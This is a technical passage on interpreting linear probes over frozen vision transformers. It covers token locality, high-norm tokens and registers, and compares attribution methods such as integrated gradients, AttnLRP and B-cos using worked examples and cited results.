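Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found a similar pattern in a ViT-B/16 trained with ImageNet labels. They scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its final token and the class token. Most high-scoring patches were in the background, while patches on the object mostly scored low. They then masked patches in the input image and reran the classifier. Masking more than half of the patches, highest scores first, did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking 70% of the patches, lowest scores first, lowered accuracy by up to 60%.

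The tokens most similar to the image summary were therefore over pixels that the classifier did not need. The highest-scoring patch was inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. ImageNet objects often fill much of the picture, so 42.7% may be no better than picking a patch at random.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the encoder spreads information about the object into background tokens. To test the role of global attention, they trained small vision transformers in which each token could attend only within a window. Using windows in every layer raised the share of images whose highest-scoring patch fell inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because a background token could resemble the class token for reasons unrelated to the object. These figures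 also do not measure how often $w^\top z_i$ peaks in the background, because cosine similarity ignores the token's norm and is the same for every class.

### How far tokens stay local

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) was the first detailed study of this question, and its results were fairly reassuring for one kind of encoder. It examined transformers trained with labels, mostly on a collection of 300 million images, and compared individual final tokens with patches of the input image using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two sets of vectors for the same images and is high when the images that are similar in one set are also similar in the other. In encoders trained to classify from the class token, a token from the interior of the grid was most similar to its own patch, but tokens at the edge also resembled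 other edge patches.

When the encoder was trained with average pooling instead, the final tokens were much less clearly tied to their own patches. Raghu and colleagues trained each linear probe on the token at one grid position, using ten images per ImageNet class. These probes did poorly on the encoder trained with a class token. On the one trained with average pooling, a single token from the last layer did about as well as all of them pooled, so every token seemed to contain much the same summary of the image. Average pooling is the readout that makes a class activation map exact, but training an encoder with it makes the tokens less local.

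However, the probe's readout is chosen separately from the encoder's training. DINOv2, for example, was not trained using an average of its patch tokens. We can't infer from the 2021 results that its tokens are all alike, or that they are local.

Raghu and colleagues also measured how strongly the centre token at each layer responds to small changes in each input pixel. About halfway through the network, the token was sensitive to most of the image, but its own patch still stood out. This largely disappeared when they measured the attention output before the residual connection. A final token can therefore be most sensitive to its own patch and still depend on distant ones.

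Siméoni and colleagues found that DINOv2's separate objective for patch tokens was not enough to keep them local in long training runs. The cosine similarity between the class token and the patch outputs gradually increased, and results on tasks such as segmentation got worse. For DINOv3, they added Gram anchoring, an objective that keeps the similarities between patch tokens close to those of a reference model.

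Whether a patch objective preserves locality also depends on what one means by it. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained pairs of encoders at four sizes, with and without the masked-patch objective that DINOv2 and DINOv3 use. They ran two tests on the frozen tokens:

- Appearance: can a linear model recover the colours, edges and texture of a patch from its token?
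- Correspondence: if one crops a region and enlarges it, do its tokens match the tokens of the same region in the full image?

In the two smaller encoder sizes, the patch objective substantially weakened correspondence but left appearance mostly intact. In the two larger sizes, it preserved or improved correspondence, but all six measures of appearance fell in the last layer. A large encoder can therefore produce sharply localised similarity maps even though a linear probe can recover less detail about the pixels from its final tokens.

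Neither test shows what information a token has taken in from other parts of the image. A token could pass both even if most of its boat score came from another patch. In the two-patch example, token 2 could encode the sky perfectly in directions that the probe ignores without changing the map.

### High-norm tokens

Some tokens carry little information about their own patch, and their length makes them easy to find. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) plotted the lengths (norms) of the final patch tokens in ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model. Most norms were between 0 and 100, but a separate group of 2.37% exceeded 150. The tokens in this group were roughly ten times as long as the others. They occurred mainly in uniform areas, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, and began to stand out around layer 15 of 40. Only the three largest DINOv2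 models had them.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained. The first two rows of the table report tests for local information, and the others report classification accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the token's grid position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
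| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Cars | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm token holds less information about its own patch than other tokens do and, on the bird and car datasets, far more about the object in the image. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large encoders learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store global information. When they trained encoders with register tokens that could store this information instead, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and ImageNet accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point.

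Other encoders only partly follow this pattern. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and extended them to more models, including DeiT-III, which is trained with labels; OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP; and two hierarchical transformers, Swin and PVT.

| Original claim | DINOv2 ViT-g | Other encoders |
|---|---|---|
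| Bright spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | Confirmed | Not always: in DINOv2 ViT-L, a token of normal length can attract most of the attention |
| High-norm tokens come with large models | Confirmed | Some small DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models have them too |
| They lie on redundant patches | Confirmed | Confirmed for DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B, weak in Swin, absent in PVT |
| They hold global instead of local information | Confirmed | Mostly confirmed for DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B, but not for PVT |
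| Registers remove them without lowering accuracy | Confirmed | Tested only on DINOv2 models |

For ViT-g, position prediction accuracy was 45.5% for ordinary tokens and 7.6% for high-norm ones, an even larger gap than in the original study. The results for OpenCLIP-B were more mixed. Its high-norm tokens were better than ordinary tokens for classification (69.5% against 59.2%) and worse for pixel reconstruction, but they predicted the exact grid position slightly more often (8.2% against 6.8%). In PVT, the high-norm tokens predicted position perfectly and were worse for classification.

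Model size is therefore a poor guide to whether an encoder has high-norm tokens, and reports can differ even for the same model. Darcet and colleagues list ViT-L among the DINOv2 sizes that have high-norm tokens, but Baxevanakis and colleagues show examples from ViT-L in which the token lengths look much cleaner than the attention map. Plotting the lengths for the exact encoder in use is safer than relying on its name.

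### The neurons behind them

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm tokens to a few neurons in the MLPs, where a neuron is one entry of an MLP's middle layer. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, high-norm tokens first appeared after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations at those tokens' positions. They searched the layers up to that point and selected the ten neurons with the highest average activation at high-norm positions.

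They could then move the high-norm tokens. For each selected neuron, they took its highest activation in the image, copied it to a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm then appeared at the new position. When they moved it to an extra token that was initially all zeros and not part of the image, the patch tokens no longer had unusual norms. The extra token acts as a register, and the encoder needs no retraining.

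The edit had almost no effect on accuracy. A linear probe on DINOv2 ViT-L stayed at 86.3% on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy did not change. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere, without adding an extra token, reduced the zero-shot accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 by about 20%. The encoder evidently needs the high-norm tokens, but they don't have to be at any particular place in the image.

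CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone has written the name of another object on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches with the writing, the success rate of this attack fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the writing instead lowered it to 7.6%. So making a token high-norm seems to remove most of its patch's influence on the result. If such a token is bright in a class activation map, the score is particularly unlikely to come from the pixels beneath it.

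Moving high-norm tokens out of the image is a reasonable way to clean up a map, but it changes the encoder, so one should rerun the probe on the edited encoder, compare its logits with the original ones, and retrain it if they differ much. Jiang and colleagues mostly studied two models and did not examine whether attention layers or position embeddings also help create high-norm tokens.

### What a high-norm token does to the map

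The product $w^\top z_i$ equals the length of $w$ times the length of the token $z_i$ times the cosine of the angle between them. A token ten times as long as its neighbours can therefore have a large product even if it is only weakly aligned with $w$.

Suppose $w$ has length 1 and an ordinary token has length 50. A token on the boat with a cosine of 0.2 has a product of 10. A high-norm token in the sky, with a length of 500 and a cosine of 0.06, has a product of 30, so it is three times as bright. Suppose also that 20 of the grid's 256 tokens are like the boat token, five are like the sky token, and the rest have products of zero. With an averaged readout, the boat contributes 0.78 to the logit and the sky 0.59, so the boat contributes more even though the brightest patches are all in the sky.

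With a cosine of −0.06, the high-norm tokens would have products of −30. A ReLU would set these to zero. Without the ReLU, min-max scaling would give the boat a value of 1 and the empty background 0.75, so almost the whole image would look like evidence for a boat.

A final layer norm removes most of the difference in length. If it brought every token to length 50 without changing its direction, the high-norm tokens in the first example would have products of 3 instead of 30. The DINOv2 classifier code averages tokens after this norm, so length alone should not produce bright spots there, but the tokens' content still can. Darcet and colleagues trained classifiers on single tokens and found that one high-norm token was enough to identify the bird species in 84.9% of images. A species probe that uses this information will give a high value to such a token even in a patch of empty sky, and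 that value is correct for the token. The result doesn't establish that a probe on averaged tokens uses this information, which depends on the probe's weights.

To check a map for high-norm tokens:

1. Take the patch tokens just before the final layer norm, compute their lengths and draw them in the same grid as the map, next to it.
2. Plot a histogram of the lengths over a few hundred images. If there are two separate groups, put the cutoff in the gap between them.
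3. Outline the tokens above the cutoff on the map and report their total contribution to the logit.

The length cutoff for high-norm tokens has to suit the encoder. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2 ViT-g, while Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the longest 2% of tokens in each model as high-norm. This makes models easier to compare, but it marks 2% of tokens even in models with no separate high-norm group, such as DINOv2 ViT-S. Measuring lengths after the final layer norm would miss the group, because that layer evens out the lengths.

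If the outlined tokens account for much of the logit, one should say so beside the map. Deleting them or replacing them with the average of their neighbours makes the map look nicer, but the map's values no longer add up to the logit. For a class-token probe, plotting the attention weights also helps, because a token of normal length can receive most of the attention.

### Registers and the missing part of the score

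Training with registers removes the bright spots but not the global information. That information moves to the register tokens, which the map does not show. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) measures how much of DINOv2's class token comes from the registers in the four published models that have them: ViT-S (21 million parameters), ViT-B (86 million), ViT-L (300 million) and ViT-g (1.1 billion).

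They first added up the attention that the class token gives to patches and to registers in the last layer, for photographs from the COCO dataset. In the two smaller models, the class token attended mainly to patches, while in ViT-L and ViT-g it gave more attention to registers. The split in ViT-g varied widely between images, and in some of them the class token gave almost no attention to patches.

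Attention alone does not show how much a token contributes, so Lappe and Giese also blocked one source at a time. They set the attention to all registers to zero, which left a class-token output made from patches alone, then did the reverse, and compared each output with the normal one by CKA. For ViT-S and ViT-B, the output from patches alone agreed almost perfectly with the normal output. This agreement broke down as the models got larger, and in ViT-g the output from registers alone was closer to the normal one. For one image, the outputs with and without the registers were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. Lappe and Giese note that the difference is not this extreme for every image.

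A further test used one training image and one test image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For ViT-L and ViT-g, a classifier trained on the normal outputs did poorly on outputs made from patches alone. Removing the registers may shift all outputs by a similar amount, and this mismatch between training and test data could explain some of the poor performance. The CKA result doesn't have this problem because CKA subtracts the mean first.

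Registers can add more than a constant, because their smaller entries can differ between images and carry information about them. In ViT-g, the longest register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, but Lappe and Giese found that a few very large entries caused this similarity and that the layer norm before the attention step scales those entries down.

These results concern the last attention step. The registers start out the same for every image, so whatever they contain about a particular image must have come from its patches in earlier layers. A map of the last step shows only what the class token receives directly from patches in that step. Suppose a boat logit of 2.0 consists of 0.2 from patches, 1.1 from registers and 0.7 from the class token's earlier content, the MLP and the biases. The patch map may be free of artefacts and line up with the hull, but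 it accounts for only 10% of the logit and leaves out the larger contribution that came through the registers.

Avoiding registers does not solve the problem in the largest models. In the original DINOv2 ViT-g without registers, the class token was already very similar to its final value after the second-to-last layer. Most of its final content came through the residual connection, and the last attention step made only small corrections. Lappe and Giese did not find this in ViT-B, so a smaller encoder may be the better choice if a readable last-layer map matters more than accuracy. In tests by Baxevanakis and colleagues, ViT-B reached 84.7% on ImageNet and ViT-g reached 87.3%, both with registers.

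CKA compares whole outputs over many images, but a probe uses only one direction for each class, so a particular boat probe on ViT-g might rely on the part that comes from patches. Splitting the logit shows whether it does. The formula for direct contributions works for registers as well as patches, so the caption can give the registers' total.

With averaged patch tokens, registers do not enter the sum, but the patches may still have received global information from them in earlier layers.

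Suppressing high-norm tokens also does not guarantee that patch tokens retain local detail. In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) gave the class token and the patch tokens separate normalisation layers in a DINOv2 ViT-L whose high-norm tokens had been suppressed by a change to the attention mechanism. Average segmentation scores rose from 64.5 to 65.6, while linear-probe accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Sharing normalisation layers had apparently reduced the local detail in the patch tokens, even without high-norm tokens. Shi and colleagues similarly found that registers did not move the highest patch scores onto the object. The share inside the box fell from 42.7% to 41.5% for the transformer trained with labels and from 39.8% to 37.6% for OpenCLIP.

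### When the map does land on the object

Many maps still match the objects in the image well, including the summed attention maps for CLIP and the contrast maps for DINOv2 probes. They could not do so if attention scrambled all the information about location.

The objection is correct about complete scrambling. If every final token held the same mixture of the whole image, all the products would be equal and the map would be flat. A map that follows the outline of a boat shows that the information the probe uses is concentrated in the tokens at those positions, which is enough for drawing a box around the boat.

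As with the dinghy on the lake, a bright patch over a boat does not show that the information came from the boat's pixels. If patch 1 in the two-patch example shows a lake and patch 2 a boat, the map is brighter over the boat, which contributes 3.5 to the logit while the lake contributes 1.5. But painting over the boat leaves the logit at 5, and painting over the lake lowers it to 0. A real encoder could plausibly move information this way, because the surroundings help to identify an object and the object's own token is a natural place to store what it is.

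Poor agreement is equally hard to interpret. A bright patch of sky may mean that the probe relies on sky, or that a token there holds information about the boat. In Shi and colleagues' masking experiment, background tokens had high scores, but the classifier hardly needed the background pixels.

A map's brightness over an object is more informative when compared across images that differ only in setting. One can show the same boat on a lake, on a trailer and on a plain grey background, and compare $w^\top z_i$ at the boat's tokens. If the products stay about the same, the evidence in those tokens comes mainly from the boat. If they fall sharply without the lake, the map was bright over the boat because of the water.

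## Tracing the score through the encoder to the pixels

Photographing the same boat in several settings tests one hypothesis at a time. A more general approach treats the encoder and the probe as a single function of the pixels, $f(x) = w^\top h(x) + b$, and traces the score back through every layer. Methods for doing this make different assumptions about attention, normalisation and the MLPs, so they can disagree about the same image. The two-patch example is a useful test of them all because its logit of 5 comes entirely from the boat patch.

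### Input times gradient

The simplest method multiplies each pixel value by the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel:

$$a_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This covers every layer, but it replaces the whole model with its first-order approximation at the image. If $f$ were linear without a constant term, the products would add up to the logit. In a transformer they usually don't, because of the softmax, the layer norms and the nonlinearities in the MLPs.

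*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so attribution by gradient gives the input no credit, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. A boat logit could flatten in the same way once the hull is clearly visible.

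Input times gradient also produces noisy maps in deep models. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (*AttnLRP*, 2024) attribute the noise to gradient shattering, in which gradients change erratically between similar inputs. The method is still useful for checking that gradients reach the pixels, but it is a weak basis for a published map.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the image $x$:

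$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the path length of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For a linear probe the bias cancels, so the sum is $w^\top(h(x) - h(x'))$. If the boat logit is 6 for a photograph and 2 for the baseline, the attributions in the map add up to 4.

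Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image. For a softmax probe, a logit near zero means little, because adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the logit without changing the predicted probabilities. It is safer to attribute the difference between two logits and report its value at the baseline.

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ also gives zero credit to pixels equal to the baseline. With a black baseline, a black hull is blank in the map however much the probe relies on it. Many encoders subtract the average ImageNet colour from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation, so a tensor of zeros after this step is a grey image. With the usual constants, black is −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80 in the red, green and blue channels. Code that passes zeros as "the black baseline" therefore computes attributions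 relative to grey instead of black.

In practice, a sum over points on the path approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they advise checking the total every time. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the encoder.

More than one map can pass this check. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik, another complete method, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them somewhat subjective. They also argued that a set of axioms singles out the straight path, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original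 uniqueness claims, and gives new sets of axioms that do characterise the method. Everyone still has to choose a baseline, and anyone who doesn't accept those axioms also has to choose a path.

### The probe's map as a weighted sum

Some of these methods connect the probe's map to the encoder's features in a simple way. Write $A(f)$ for the map of a function $f$, and call the method linear in the output if

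$$A(\lambda f + \mu g) = \lambda A(f) + \mu A(g)$$

The probe's logit is $\sum_k w_k h_k(x) + b$, where $h_k$ is the $k$-th feature that the probe receives. The bias is the same for every image, so its gradient is zero and its map is blank. Applying linearity to the remaining terms gives

$$A(f) = \sum_k w_k\, A(h_k)$$

The probe's map is the sum of the maps of the encoder's individual features, each multiplied by the probe's weight for that feature. This holds for input times gradient because differentiation is linear, and for integrated gradients because integration is also linear. Gairola and colleagues note the same relation for several other methods. The token-level map for averaged patches is a special case, in which the map of feature $k$ is its value at each token divided by $N$.

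Suppose feature 1 has the map (0.8, 0.2) over two patches, feature 2 has the map (0.1, 0.9), and the probe's weights are 1 and −1.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, weight 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Feature 2, weight −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Probe's map | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

The score is 0 even though both encoder features equal 1. If both features had the map (0.5, 0.5), the probe's map would also be blank. A blank region therefore doesn't show that the encoder didn't use that region, because features that depend on the same region can cancel in the probe.

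Because of this identity, the arbitrary vector that all classes of a softmax probe can share still changes their maps when the method traces the score to the pixels. Contrast maps remove it here too, and one can compute them by subtracting one class's finished map from another's.

The identity can also save computing time, but only when someone wants more maps of the same image than the encoder has features, for example to compare several probes with a thousand classes each. For an encoder with 768 features, 768 backward passes give the map of every feature, and any linear probe's map of that image is then a weighted sum of those maps.

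Common processing steps break the identity because they are not linear:

- Taking absolute values turns the probe's map into (0.7, 0.7), while adding the absolute values of the weighted feature maps gives (0.9, 1.1).
- A ReLU turns the probe's map into (0.7, 0). Applying it to each weighted feature map before adding gives (0.8, 0.2).
- Starting from the softmax probability brings in the other classes through a nonlinear function.

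*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) takes absolute values and applies min-max scaling to every map in its benchmark. This makes the maps comparable in shape, but evidence for a class then looks the same as evidence against it.

### Attention rollout and its class-specific successor

Attention rollout estimates how much each input patch feeds into the final tokens. It averages the attention matrices over heads, mixes each with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results through the layers:

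$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\, R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The map is the class token's row of the last $R_\ell$. For an averaged readout, one can average the rows of the patch tokens instead.

The rollout formula contains no probe weights, so every class and every probe gets the same map. It also leaves out the value vectors, the MLPs and the layer norms. In the two-patch example, rollout gives the boat and the sky 0.5 each because both patches get equal attention. But the score depends on the value vectors, and only the boat's is useful.

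Rollout's fixed half-and-half mixture of attention and the residual connection is another strong assumption. After 12 layers, the path that uses only residual connections has a weight of $1/2^{12}$, or about 0.02%. Raghu and colleagues found that tokens in real encoders stay most sensitive to their own patches, partly because of the residual connection. This suggests that rollout can exaggerate how much the tokens mix.

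Chefer, Gur and Wolf made rollout depend on the class in 2021. (Gairola and colleagues' tests listed this method as CGW1.) For each layer, it multiplies the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights by a relevance value for those weights, keeps the positive part and averages over heads:

$$\bar A_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A_\ell^h \odot R_\ell^h\big)^+$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, and $R_\ell^h$ is the relevance that a separate backward pass assigns to the attention weights. The method then multiplies the matrices $\bar A_\ell$ as rollout does. A later version drops the separate pass and uses the attention weights in place of $R_\ell^h$.

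In the later version, the gradient includes how useful the boat and sky patches are to the probe. The two-patch map becomes 3 for the boat and 0.5 for the sky, and the sky's 0.5 comes entirely from the identity matrix. If the sky counted against "boat", with a dot product of −10 instead of 0, the logit would fall from 5 to 0. The map would stay the same, because taking the positive part sets the sky's negative value to zero.

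The MLPs influence this map only through the gradients and relevances, because the final product multiplies attention matrices and has no factor for what an MLP does to a token. Achtibat and colleagues also point out that the original version approximates a mean squared relevance, so its values are not shares of the score and shouldn't be reported as contributions to a logit. The map can still be a reasonable picture of which patches support a class.

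### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims for conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total as the score passes back to the pixels. For a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i + b_j$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j W_{ji}x_i\, \frac{R_j}{z_j + \varepsilon}$$

where the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its share of the output, and the bias absorbs its own share.

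Transformers contain operations for which this rule was not designed, and older versions handled them in different ways. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations did not pass relevance through the MLP blocks at all. AttnLRP has a rule for each operation:

- **MLP nonlinearity.** It has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through unchanged.
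- **Matrix product.** Attention multiplies weights by values, and the scores by which it chooses those weights are products of queries and keys. In each product, half of every term's relevance goes to one factor and half to the other.
- **Softmax.** AttnLRP linearises it at the current attention scores $x_i$. With attention weights $s_i$, the rule is $R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\big)$.
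- **Layer normalisation.** The divisor counts as a constant, so the division passes relevance on unchanged. Differentiating through it would make a token's relevance cancel almost completely, as Grad-CAM values do when a layer norm follows the average.

A drawback of the softmax rule is that it can return different relevance for the same softmax output. Suppose two tokens have equal attention scores, so that each gets a weight of 0.5, and the relevance of these weights is 1 and 0. If both scores are 1, the rule returns 0.5 and −0.5. If both are 0, it returns 0 and 0. In both cases the incoming relevance is 1 and the outgoing total is 0. CDAM depends on the overall level of the attention scores for the same reason.

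Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing part to a hidden bias, because a softmax over $N$ inputs gives $1/N$ even when they are all zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. They consider strict conservation worse here because most rules that enforce it can become numerically unstable.

In the two-patch example, the bias can absorb half of the logit. If the queries, keys and values are linear in the patches and the sky's attention score is 0 in both rows, the boat's scores are −0.85 for token 1 and 0.85 for token 2. Half of the logit, 2.5, goes to the boat's value vector and the other half to the attention weights. The softmax rule turns the second half into −0.44 and 0.44, which cancel. After the split between queries and keys, the boat has 2.28 and the sky 0.22. The map ranks the patches correctly but adds up to only 2.5.

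Token 2 attends to the boat because of the sky patch's query. AttnLRP gives the sky patch some credit for this, so its 0.22 is not an error. Input times gradient and integrated gradients also give it some credit.

For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues add the $\gamma$ rule, which favours positive contributions in linear layers, because the basic rule gave visibly noisy maps. The weighted-sum identity still holds when the $\gamma$ rule is used inside the encoder, since the rules' coefficients there depend on the activations and not on the class, but it fails when the $\gamma$ rule is used at the probe. If two features contribute 2 and −1 to a logit of 1, the $\gamma$ rule with $\gamma = 1$ doubles the positive contribution and rescales the total, giving 1.33 and −0.33. The probe should therefore use the basic rule.

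LRP maps also depend on the model's implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that have the same output for every input but different LRP maps. A more ordinary case is a probe on standardised features, where LRP maps, like token-level maps, depend on whether the code folds the standardisation into the probe's weights.

AttnLRP needs about as much computing as one ordinary backward pass because it changes only the local derivatives. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a modified gradient. However, the software is hard to reuse on new architectures. Nishankar and colleagues ran AttnLRP only on a plain ViT-B/16, because the released toolbox had no rules for the windowed, pooled or linear attention in their other models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the operations in the graph that automatic differentiation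 already builds, so users would not have to write code for each architecture.

### B-cos encoders

B-cos networks change the encoder so that its own computation supplies the map. They replace each linear unit with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\, \hat w^\top x$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, and $B$ is usually 2. For $\hat w = (1, 0)$, the inputs (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5. A linear unit returns 5 and 3, while the B-cos unit returns 5 and 1.8, because the cosine of 0.6 shrinks the second output further. To produce a large output, a unit's weights have to point in nearly the same direction as its input.

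The factor in front of $x$ depends on $x$, but for a given image it is just a set of numbers. Without biases, one can multiply these factors through all the layers and write the output as

$$y(x) = W(x)\,x$$

The contribution of pixel $i$ to class $c$ is $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) explains that attention already has this form, because it is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. The B-cos version of a transformer therefore keeps the attention layers and changes the linear layers around them.

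The formula is exact for one image, but $W(x)$ changes when the image changes. The formula takes the attention weights as given, so no pixel gets credit for setting them. In the two-patch example, this gives the boat 5 and the sky 0. Completeness also fails slightly in some encoders. The class token, the registers and any position vectors the encoder adds to the tokens start out as learned constants, so their contribution belongs to no pixel. Comparing the map's total with the logit shows the size of that contribution.

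Training such an encoder from scratch takes a lot of compute. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead convert existing networks in *B-cosification*, and Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to large vision transformers in *Align Once to Explain*. They build a B-cos copy of a frozen encoder and train it on unlabelled images to reproduce the original's final image vector and its tokens at one third, two thirds and full depth. One then freezes the copy and trains a linear probe on it as usual.

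The appendix to *Align Once to Explain* gives these accuracies for linear probes. The right-hand columns average over ImageNet and nine smaller datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, B-cos copy | Ten datasets, original | Ten datasets, B-cos copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-S/16 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 84.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 86.9% | 86.6% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
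| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 83.8% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Average accuracy falls by less than one percentage point in every row except that of the supervised model, whose copy does slightly better than the original. The older conversion method reached only 73.6% on ImageNet for DINOv3 ViT-B/16. Losses are larger on some individual tasks. For SigLIP 2 on a dataset of aircraft models, accuracy fell by 2.4 points in the appendix and by 5.4 in the main paper, whose results differ somewhat from the appendix throughout. Anyone with a fine-grained task should measure the loss on their own data.

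Converting another encoder may not need much data. For SigLIP 2, Maser and colleagues reached 83.3% on ImageNet with 150,000 unlabelled images, compared with 83.8% with 15 million. They tested only general-purpose encoders, so it is unclear whether this holds for a histopathology encoder.

On grids of four images, the B-cos maps also put far more of their positive values in the correct cell than AttnLRP did on the original encoders. But this comparison changes the network as well as the method. When Maser and colleagues applied integrated gradients and Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method to the DINOv3 copy, those maps also became much better localised. Part of the improvement therefore comes from using a network whose evidence is easier to localise, and that part can't count as a better explanation of the original DINOv3.

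The copy is a separate model. According to Hugging Face's *ALOEv2 (multi-resolution DINOv3)*, a newer release's tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 with DINOv3's before the final layer norm, but only 0.78 to 0.86 after it. Probes usually read the tokens after that norm, so a probe trained on the original encoder needs retraining on the copy, and the resulting map explains the new probe. Hugging Face's *ALOE* lists copies with trained ImageNet probes, under a licence that prohibits commercial use.

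### Choosing a method

The last column gives each method's values for the boat and the sky in the two-patch example, with a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients.

| Method | Values add up to | Depends on the probe | Resolution | Computing cost per map | Boat, sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level map (averaged patches) | Logit minus bias | Yes | Patch | One forward pass | 1.5, 3.5 |
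| Input times gradient | Nothing fixed in general | Yes | Pixel | One forward, one backward pass | 4.11, 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | Logit minus baseline logit | Yes | Pixel | 20 to 300 of each | 4.67, 0.33 |
| Attention rollout | 1, whatever the score | No | Patch | One forward pass, storing all attention | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf (later version) | Nothing fixed | Yes | Patch | One of each, storing all attention | 3, 0.5 |
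| AttnLRP | Logit, minus what biases and softmax absorb | Yes | Pixel | One forward, one modified backward pass | 2.28, 0.22 |
| B-cos | Logit, minus the share of learned constants | Yes | Pixel | One of each, after conversion and a new probe | 5, 0 |

(Input times gradient adds up to 5 in this example only because its attention terms happen to cancel.)

The token-level map shows exactly where in the token grid the score arises, and no other method in the table improves on it for that purpose. The other methods are worth using only for claims about pixels. Integrated gradients suits a small number of images that have a natural baseline, when the attributions must add up to a stated difference in score. AttnLRP is more practical for thousands of images, or when no baseline makes sense. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method gives a quick overview of the patches that support a class, if evidence against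 the class doesn't matter. Rollout can show where attention might have carried information, but it can't support any claim about a probe.

A B-cos encoder makes most sense before anyone has chosen an encoder or deployed a probe, because switching later means replacing the model that needed explaining.

Pixel-level methods give every pixel a value, and much of the fine texture may be noise. Adding the signed values within each patch gives a coarser map to compare with the token-level map. Patches that are bright in the token-level map but close to zero in the summed pixel map are the most likely to hold evidence that attention brought in from elsewhere, so they are the ones to mask first in the image.

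## Testing whether a map is faithful

You can test a map by masking suspicious patches, but easier tests can reveal a bad map before you edit any images. The table lists four tests for a linear probe on a frozen encoder, in the order to run them.

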